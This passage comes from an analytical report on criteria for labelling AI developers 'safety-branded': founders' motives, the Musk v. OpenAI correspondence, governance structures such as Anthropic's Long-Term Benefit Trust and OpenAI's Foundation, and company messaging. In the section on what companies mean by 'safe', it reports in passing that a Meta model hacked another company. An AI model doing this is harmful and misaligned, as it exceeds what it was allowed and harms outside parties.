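Taking quotations and signatures together, and allowing later accounts where earlier ones are thin, a coder would get roughly these results.

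| Company | Weak version | Strong version | Best evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Yes | Yes | Launch statement and company name |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Launch-day interview with Musk and Altman |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, from later accounts | Amodei's explanation of leaving OpenAI |
| xAI | Yes | Borderline | Musk's argument for a truth-seeking AI |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | None from around the founding |
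| Meta | No | No | None |
| Mistral | No | No | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | None found |

Under the weak version, every leading American developer except Meta counts as safety-branded. People usually want to know whether Anthropic behaves differently from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, and the weak version is nearly useless for that because it puts all four in the same group.

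It also produces a poor comparison group. SSI has no score in the AI Safety Index, so if the coder treats "unknown" as "no", the comparison is between four labelled companies and five unlabelled ones (Meta, Mistral and three Chinese developers), of which only Meta is American. A gap between the two groups could come from founders' beliefs, but it could just as well come from American regulation, from several of the unlabelled companies preferring open-weight models, or from differences in which companies answered the survey.

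The strong version of the criterion, which requires founders to have said they started the company because of AI risk, excludes Google DeepMind and leaves xAI in doubt. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a reader cares about motive. Legg wrote about the danger years before OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI or xAI existed, but Google DeepMind fails because he and Hassabis never said it was why they started the company. A coder who finds that perverse probably cares more about belief than motive, and should accept that a criterion based on belief won't separate the leading developers.

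### Sincerity, headcount and departures

Coders can observe what founders say but not whether they mean it. Even people with unusual access can offer only impressions. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, talked to him for more than 30 hours and to about 100 people around him. Fortune (2026) reported that Mallaby told an audience he was very confident Hassabis's "values are good". He may well be right, but nobody could turn his method into a coding rule.

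In September 2017, after nearly two years of working with Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Sutskever asked him in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They added that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the email, which is a court exhibit. If his co-founders couldn't tell what motivated him, a coder working from press cuttings has little chance of doing so.

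Founders also have reasons to talk about danger whether or not they believe in it. A warning can attract donors and recruits who share the fear, and it can build support for rules that burden competitors. In June 2015 Altman told Musk about a letter calling for AI regulation. He planned to release it only after the new laboratory was under way, with a message that the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He clearly chose the timing and message with appearances in mind, but the opinion seems to have been his own, because he had argued for regulation on his blog months earlier, when he had no laboratory to promote.

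A rule that requires only one founder to have warned about AI also favours companies with more founders. If each founder had a 20 per cent chance of having warned publicly, independently of the others, a company with three founders, like DeepMind, would pass 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). One with eleven, like OpenAI, would pass 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹¹). Restricting the rule to the founding chief executive removes this bias but also excludes Legg. Requiring a majority is fairer in principle, but most co-founders have left no public record on the subject.

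Of OpenAI's founders, Musk left the board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, and Sutskever left in 2024 to start SSI. A study of OpenAI's origins can still count both men's beliefs. A description of OpenAI today should count only the founders who still run it, because otherwise Sutskever's beliefs would count toward labeling two rival companies as safety-branded.

A founder can draw different conclusions from the same belief over time. In 2015, Musk's fear of DeepMind was one of his reasons for backing a nonprofit. By December 2016, the same fear had made him wonder whether the nonprofit form had been "the wrong move", because it lacked urgency. A coder would record the same belief on both dates, even though Musk's conclusion had nearly reversed.

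### Private motives in Musk v. OpenAI

For one company, OpenAI, some of the founders' private writing is available as well as their public statements. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case made years of the founders' emails and private notes public, and OpenAI published more of the correspondence in its own defence.

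The emails support the view that fear of AI helped to create OpenAI. Altman opened the discussion in May 2015 by telling Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first. A month later he wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. In October Altman proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. Musk wrote in November that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief", even if that meant less time for his other companies.

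Private letters are also written for an audience. Altman wanted money and public support from Musk, who was rich and already famous for fearing AI, so talk of safety would persuade him. The correspondence is better evidence of Musk's views, because he had nobody to win over and was offering to pay.

The emails correct the public record most on the subject of openness. OpenAI's founders presented wide sharing of AI as a matter of principle, but in January 2016 Sutskever told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". A few weeks earlier, Musk had said that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founders treat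 openness partly as a recruiting tool, but they keep returning to the dangers of AI even when no recruits are reading.

Founders often feared that one person would use AI to take power. Musk complained in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They named Hassabis as a possible dictator, then told Musk that his own terms would let him become one. A rule that counts only accidents and loss of control as catastrophes would exclude much of this evidence. OpenAI easily passes the strong version if the rule also counts one person seizing power through AI.

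The record also includes later remarks about money. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted that line when she sent the case to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's side treated the notes as proof of bad faith. But Brockman wrote them almost two years after the founding, during a fight over turning OpenAI into a business, so they are better evidence about that fight than about why he joined in 2015.

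At trial in Oakland in spring 2026, OpenAI's founders contradicted one another about their motives. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both men had something to gain from their accounts. OpenAI was defending its corporate structure, and it argued that Musk's suit was meant to help xAI, his AI company, as PBS reported.

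The court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk announced an appeal. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the time limit, and Michigan Public (2026) concluded that they had sidestepped the question about the mission. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding that the suit was late. A coder therefore can't treat the verdict as proof that OpenAI kept or abandoned its mission.

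No comparable archive of private emails exists for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or SSI. Their founders may have written equally awkward things about recruits, rivals and money, but no court has made them publish it. A coder who lets private emails decide OpenAI's label is using a test that can't be applied to the other three. It would be fairer to code every company on public statements and record the emails in a separate column, as a check on how far OpenAI's founders meant what they said.

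## Legal form and control

Founders can change their minds or leave, so some try to bind their company through its legal form. Under this criterion, a coder examines what the company's directors must consider, who can sue them and who can replace them, and ignores what people at the company say about AI risk. Much of the evidence is in public filings, so this criterion is easier to check than a founder's motives.

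### What a benefit corporation changes

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires the chief executive. The directors can turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but if an investor objects, they have to defend the decision as good for stockholders in the long run.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) have a wider duty than those of an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock listing, lists three things its board must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

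The public benefit corporation (PBC) form permits caution much more than it requires it. If a PBC's board delays a new model for six months of extra testing and loses $1 billion in sales, the directors can say openly that they did it to protect the public. In theory they have the same duty to balance profit against the public interest if they skip the tests and release the model. But Delaware's statute protects their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. A board that discussed the risks and kept good minutes would probably be protected.

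Only stockholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for striking the wrong balance, so someone harmed by a model cannot enforce this duty. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a lawsuit then would have needed holders of about $19 billion in stock. At the closing price on 20 November, the day after trading began, about 22,500 shares would have been enough. Investors can use this right whether they think Anthropic is too cautious or reckless.

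Delaware law requires little reporting from a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter requires it.

Nevada, where xAI registered, has stricter requirements than Delaware. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, a Nevada benefit corporation must have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year, and must publish a report. Its purpose is also broader. xAI committed to having a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", whereas a Delaware company chooses a specific benefit. Neither commitment shows concern about AI, since a company in any industry could make the Nevada one and a Delaware company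 could choose to promote the arts.

### What benefit status leaves alone

Becoming a PBC does not change who elects a company's directors. Explaining why it wanted more than PBC status, Anthropic wrote that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Benefit status allows directors to consider the public, but it does not make them answerable to the public or change what they stand to gain.

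Stockholders can also remove PBC status without a public vote. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has needed only a proposal from its board and approval by a majority of its voting stock to become a conventional company, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

A company that wants a firmer commitment therefore has to change who chooses its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this in different ways.

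### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned an outside check on its board from the start. Its first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which lawyers then spent two years revising. The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it elect some of the directors.

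The Trust influences Anthropic indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it. If management ignored them, they could appoint directors who would stop the release or replace the chief executive. Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

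The Trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design it, described the schedule in a 2023 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Anthropic thought that simple governance worked best for a young company and that outside checks mattered more as the company's effects on society grew. The board now has seven seats, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

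The Trust has not kept all four of its seats on Anthropic's board filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors chosen by the Trust as of early October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. Although the Trust was entitled to control the board, the vacancy meant that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the casting vote if the two groups had disagreed.

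Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Of the original group, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained in October 2026. He chaired the Trust, whose members also included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs had become the fourth trustee and that the remaining seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

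A trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even without owning any shares. A rule that depends on whether trustees are financially disinterested should therefore specify whether possible future employment counts as a financial interest. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient with management as a trustee.

### How stockholders can change the Trust

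Anthropic did not want to make an untested structure permanent, so its lawyers included several ways to amend it. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders and, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, could also agree on them with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers over the trustees' objections. Morley and his colleagues call this last power "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees.

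According to automated source checks by the Longterm Wiki (2026), the supermajority required for one route rose from 75 to 85 per cent of the relevant voting power in November 2025. At 85 per cent, any group with more than 15 per cent of those votes can save the Trust by withholding them. Whether the clause is a serious threat therefore depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic, a private company, did not publish a full list of holders.

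The agreement that governs the Trust was also private. In the charter in force in October 2026, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust, and so presumed that the override mechanism was in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might bind the Trust to appoint certain directors. The Wall Street Journal similarly complained that month that Anthropic was courting public investors while the rules of a body that could choose most of its board remained undisclosed, in an article republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

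### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's listing gave outside investors a lot of stock but very little control. Anthropic reported that it offered 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. These are Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Just before the sale, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues later. Amazon and Google, with about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters.

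| Who votes | Directors they elect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Four of seven | A board committee can contest one of the four |
| Founders (Class F) and public stockholders (Class A) | Three of seven | The founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote |

If most of the remaining founders can't agree how to vote, their share generally follows the Class A votes. Otherwise they win every general vote, so ordinary stockholders can no longer outvote management, even if they all want faster releases and higher profits.

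This protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the Trust. Under the new rules, if the Trust appoints a particular one of its four directors, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which it can do because Nasdaq exempts "controlled" companies from having an independent one, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains.

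The Trust can therefore choose three of seven directors freely. It needs the fourth for a majority, and the committee and the employees can obstruct that choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the listing, critics mostly worried about Amazon, Google and other investors, but the founders now look like the more important check on the Trust.

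Anthropic's founders hold their power through the Class F share, which will disappear once most of them have left. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its 2025 restructuring

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a business in 2019, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and within four days OpenAI agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

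OpenAI later tried to loosen the nonprofit's control. An early plan would have given the nonprofit little say over the business and left it mainly to make charitable grants. Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to block the restructuring. The attorneys general could intervene because state officials supervise charities. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI would keep the nonprofit in control after all.

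The negotiations took 18 months, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 per cent of the company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO* (2025) values that stake at $130 billion, which implies the company was worth about $500 billion.

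The Foundation holds only 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, but it has a separate right to appoint and remove every director. California included that right in the agreement under which it did not object to the restructuring. The agreement also covers the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

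On paper these powers are greater than those of Anthropic's Trust. The Foundation appoints all the directors, and its committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. The attorneys general also provide a form of enforcement that Anthropic lacks, because they are public officials with no shares to protect. Anthropic's Trust answers to the company and to groups of its long-standing stockholders, who can go to court if the trustees break its rules. (A trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries needs somebody who can do that.)

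The Foundation is less independent than the Trust in other ways, because many of its directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which should make the Foundation more independent. The arrival of Paul Christiano in September 2026 should also help. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, is a director of the Foundation and attends OpenAI Group's board as a nonvoting observer.

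Ordinarily, however, management still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The committee can halt a release if it chooses to step in, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has not yet halted one.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

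DeepMind's founders wanted a check of this kind before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Their 2014 deal with Google included an ethics board meant to serve as one, but Google never published a list of the board's members, and there is no public record of any decision it made.

The founders then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. The founders had little to bargain with because Google owned DeepMind and had covered years of losses. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

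The episode is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about risk, because a long argument with an employer is harder than signing a statement. On legal form, however, it counts against Google DeepMind, because Google kept control. A coder who gives the company credit for trying is again judging intentions instead of legal form.

### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI had benefit status for about a year and then gave it up. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company, and it became a benefit corporation in April. By 9 May 2024 it had ended that status, without an announcement. By then Musk's suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission was already under way.

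Few people noticed for more than a year that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. In May 2025, Musk's lawyers still called it a benefit corporation in a court filing, as did a Fortune report on OpenAI's restructuring. MEXC's *xAI quietly drops public accountability tag* (2025) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, eventually obtained the company's records from Nevada. CNBC first reported the change in August 2025, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* repeated CNBC's finding that it was in the secretary of state's files.

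xAI had already merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. Cryptopolitan's *xAI quietly drops public accountability tag* (2025) reports that the merger paperwork did not restore the status. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

xAI did not explain the change, so its motive is unclear. Perhaps Musk wanted simpler paperwork before raising money, or perhaps the status had only ever been for show. Either way, the company could end its commitment without telling the public. The status had lasted long enough for perhaps one annual report to fall due. The case also shows why a coder should check the state's register and not rely on news reports or even a company's own lawyers.

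### Critics and defenders

The main criticism of Anthropic's Trust is that nobody outside the company can tell whether it would survive a serious conflict. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has never shown publicly that the Trust could do something they dislike. The article predates the listing, which moved most of the voting power to the founders, but the same objection applies to them.

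Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership in October 2026 supports this. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises and Stubbs about running large scientific projects, but unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees had made a career of AI safety research. If management said a model was safe, the trustees would have to rely on someone else to tell them if that was wrong. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

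Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and has said it isn't ready to offer it as a model for others. Its lawyers argue that a structure nobody could amend would also be dangerous, because trustees can make mistakes. They also point out that the supermajority required for amendments grows as the technology becomes more powerful. The Trust has not visibly intervened, but Anthropic never expected it to involve itself in ordinary business. The company designed it for extreme events, such as a choice between checking a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market.

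Those are reasonable answers to the charge that the Trust is quiet, but they explain its secrecy less well, because Anthropic could have published the trust agreement without giving up any flexibility. Morley and his colleagues helped create the Trust, so their account is more useful for understanding how it is meant to work than for judging whether it will.

OpenAI's critics have a harder case to explain, because its nonprofit board did use its power in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. They can say that the board had full legal power but still had to reinstate him, because employees could leave and investors could withhold money. Defenders can reply that the directors explained themselves badly and might have kept the staff's support if they had dismissed him over a specific danger. One failed dismissal isn't enough to decide between these views, but it does show that legal control gives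 a board less power when most of the staff would leave with the chief executive.

### Three rules for legal form

A coder could base at least three rules on legal form and control. Under the status rule, a developer counts as safety-branded if it is a benefit corporation on the chosen date. The control rule requires a body whose members have no personal financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The use rule requires public evidence that such a body has overruled management at least once. The table applies each rule on 1 January 2024 and in early December 2026.

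| Company | Status, 2024 | Status, 2026 | Control, 2024 | Control, 2026 | Use, 2024 | Use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline | No | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| SSI | Not yet founded | Unknown | Not yet founded | Unknown | Not yet founded | Unknown |
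| Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No | No | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The status rule is the easiest to apply and the least informative. Two companies qualify on each date, but OpenAI replaces xAI, though few people would say that OpenAI became more concerned about safety than it had been as a business under a nonprofit. The rule also favours American companies unless it includes foreign equivalents, such as France's *société à mission*, a company with a social purpose in its statutes.

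The control rule comes closer to what people mean when they say that a company has limited its own freedom to act. Its result for Anthropic depends on the threshold. At the start of 2024 the Trust could fill only one of five board seats, so Anthropic would pass if the rule required the Trust to choose at least one director, but not if it required a majority. Today Anthropic passes the majority threshold only if the Trust's contested fourth seat counts.

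Whether OpenAI passes depends on what "no financial stake" means. The Foundation's directors may have nothing to gain personally, but the Foundation itself owns a stake worth at least $130 billion, which pays for its charitable work. If OpenAI slowed down and its value halved, the Foundation would lose at least $65 billion. Anthropic's Trust would lose nothing in the same situation, because its stock has no claim on profits. A rule that covers the controlling body as well as its members would exclude OpenAI, leaving Anthropic as the only developer that could pass.

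The rule should also require the controlling body to have a duty to a mission concerned with advanced AI. Charitable foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, so foundation control alone is not evidence of a company's views on AI. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation would both meet this condition.

Only OpenAI passes the use rule, and it passes because of a decision that lasted less than a week. If the rule counted only companies' current structures, none would pass. The rule also treats a lack of public evidence as failure, although a board might have privately talked management out of a release, or a chief executive might have held a model back because the board would have objected. The rule also risks being circular, because stopping a dangerous release is itself safety conduct.

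## How companies present themselves now

Under this criterion, a company counts as safety-branded if it currently sells itself as the safe choice to customers, recruits, investors or governments. Most people know a company from its website, adverts and job listings, and few read its charter or know who elects its directors.

How a company presents itself now is the most literal reading of "branded", and the only criterion that a company can meet by writing copy. xAI, which Quartz reports is now called SpaceXAI, heads its careers page "Build AI that advances humanity". If the company added "safe" before "AI", a careless coder would have to reconsider its label, even though nothing else about the company had changed.

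### Sampling pages and counting claims

The coder should first fix a sample, so that nobody can pick pages to suit a conclusion. A reasonable sample is each company's home page, about page, launch posts, job adverts and paid advertising over one year, with a saved copy of everything. A shorter period could catch a company at an unusual moment. For example, Anthropic launched two models on 9 November 2026 and began pitching its shares to investors the next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

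The coder should then count claims rather than words. A claim is a statement that the company or its products prevent some harm, and a repeated claim counts once per page. Anthropic's about page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, contains "safe" or a related word 14 times, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's about pages each contain such words twice. But most of Anthropic's 14 uses repeat three claims: that it builds safer systems, does research on safety and pushes other companies to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make one claim each, so the ratio between Anthropic and either company is seven to one for words but three to one for claims.

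Word lists also pick up irrelevant uses of a word. SpaceXAI's *Build AI that advances humanity* offers recruits a retirement plan to "secure your financial future", and a coder who searched for "secure" would count that as a safety claim. PPC Land counted the words in an essay that Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026 and found "balance of power" 23 times and "advertising" not once. Those counts are some evidence of what he wanted to discuss, but they don't show whether he was claiming that Meta's AI is safe.

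Finally, the coder decides whether safety is the main claim on a page, one among several, or absent. Safety is the main claim if it appears in the headline or in the sentence where the company describes itself.

### A small sample from 2026

Anthropic puts safety first when it describes itself. Its home page headline in November was "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". On its about page in June, it called itself a "safety-first company" and asked recruits whether they wanted to help "build the future of safe AI".

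Anthropic describes its products differently. In short notices about new models on its home page, it wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new bar in coding, finance and the sciences, that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40 per cent less to run than its predecessor on typical workloads, and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was at least 30 per cent faster. None of the notices mentions safety, though each links to a system card, where Anthropic reports the model's safety tests.

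Anthropic's most expensive message of the year was its Super Bowl advertising in February, when a spot cost $8 million. It used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Wisconsin School of Business describes this as a swipe at OpenAI, which had announced plans to put adverts in ChatGPT. Sam Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", and Fortune (2026) described the exchange as part of a wider fight over brand, trust and safety. A coder could call the advert a claim about trust, but it doesn't mention preventing harm.

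On its about page, OpenAI states its mission and then claims to be "building safe and beneficial AGI". In a text mostly about scientific breakthroughs, Google DeepMind writes that it works "safely and responsibly". It also tells recruits that it wants people who will help "build AI responsibly".

xAI and Mistral sell other things. In SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, xAI offers faster scientific discovery and a chatbot designed to "maximize truth and objectivity". SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advert, asks for curiosity and a strong work ethic. Mistral promises to make AI open to all in Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, where "responsibility" comes last in a list of qualities its founders wanted, after cost efficiency. To customers, Mistral sells control over where their AI runs.

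Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes the goal of the lab that built it as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Zuckerberg's August essay discussed risk, but whether that counts as safety branding depends on what "safe" means.

| Company | Documents | Main selling point | Safety claim |
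|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Home page, about page | Safety | Main |
| Anthropic | Model notices, Super Bowl advert | Capability and price; no adverts | Absent |
| OpenAI | About page | AGI that benefits everyone | One among several |
| Google DeepMind | About page, recruiting text | Scientific breakthroughs | One among several |
| Meta | Model launch | Superintelligence for everyone | Absent |
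| Meta | Zuckerberg's essay | Spreading the power of AI widely | Depends on the meaning of "safe" |
| xAI | About text, careers page, job advert | Understanding the universe | Absent |
| Mistral | About page, launch post | Openness and control | Absent |

These scores are an illustration, not a finding, because the documents differ from company to company. Suppose the coder gives a document 2 points if safety is its main claim, 1 if safety is one claim among several and 0 if it makes no safety claim. Anthropic's home page, about page, model notices and advert score 2, 2, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. OpenAI also averages 1, but only its about page is scored. The tie depends on which documents are included, because OpenAI ran a Super Bowl advert too, and if that scored 0, its average would fall to 0.5.

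If safety must be the main claim on the home or about page, only Anthropic counts as safety-branded. If any safety claim is enough, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count too. Anthropic's critics agree that it has a safety brand. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a statement attacking the company's "safety" branding, which it contrasted with a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. The statement criticises Anthropic's conduct, but it is also evidence that the company is safety-branded, because there would be little point in attacking a brand that nobody recognised.

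The absence of a safety claim is weaker evidence than the presence of one. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines found it worse to voice a fear about themselves than to say nothing. Airlines spend heavily on preventing crashes but rarely mention them in adverts. A careful AI developer might say little about safety for the same reason.

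### What companies mean by "safe"

When Ilya Sutskever launched SSI, he told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety". Nuclear engineers try to prevent rare disasters that would harm people who never chose to use the product. Trust and safety teams at internet companies remove abuse, fraud and illegal content, and a company can be good at this work but bad at preventing disasters, or the reverse.

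"Safe" has two other common meanings. Parents and legislators often use it to mean that a chatbot won't harm children, and business customers often use it to mean that a model is reliable. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, whether or not its staff worry about human extinction. Anthropic appeals to such customers when it writes on its about page that building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" is a collective responsibility and that "the market agrees". Mistral offers clients "production reliability" without calling it safety, so a coder who counts reliability for Anthropic should count it for Mistral too.

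How a company's safety record looks also depends on which meaning of safety is used. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised xAI because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over child safety, citing a $375 million jury finding. They also noted lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' deaths. These are serious harms, but most fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote a product as safer than its rivals although it differs little from them on the largest risks.

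Meta and Mistral warn instead that too few people could control AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that this is Zuckerberg's main fear. Mistral told Axios that it was a risk for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Both arguments could be right, even though they suit companies that want to distribute AI widely. OpenAI's founders also feared an AI dictatorship, and a coder who counted that as concern about catastrophe should count Zuckerberg's essay too.

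The result would be uncomfortable, since he published the essay days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The coder could avoid it by counting only claims about harm from a company's own models, but that would also exclude some of the evidence about OpenAI's founders. It would be better to record which harm each claim concerns, with a separate entry for claims that name none, such as "safety at the frontier." Anthropic's statement on its about page that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity" would count as catastrophe prevention.

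### Where messages and conduct diverge

The Future of Life Institute's panel found a gap between leaders' messages and their companies' conduct, and most of that gap concerns lobbying. The panel contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with the behaviour of Google, which it called "largely uncooperative on policy". It criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and for its connection to a political fundraising group, Leading the Future.

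xAI's gap is of a different kind. Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed, but his company has said little about policy. xAI's own pages make no safety promise that its lobbying could contradict, so the contrast is between an owner and his company. A coder who samples only company copy would miss it, while one who includes Musk's posts and interviews might give xAI the label.

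Messaging still has some predictive value despite these gaps. In the small sample above, the companies that made safety claims on their own pages also had the three highest overall grades in the July index. This match is partly circular, because public messaging counts toward the grades.

### The retreat from promises to pause

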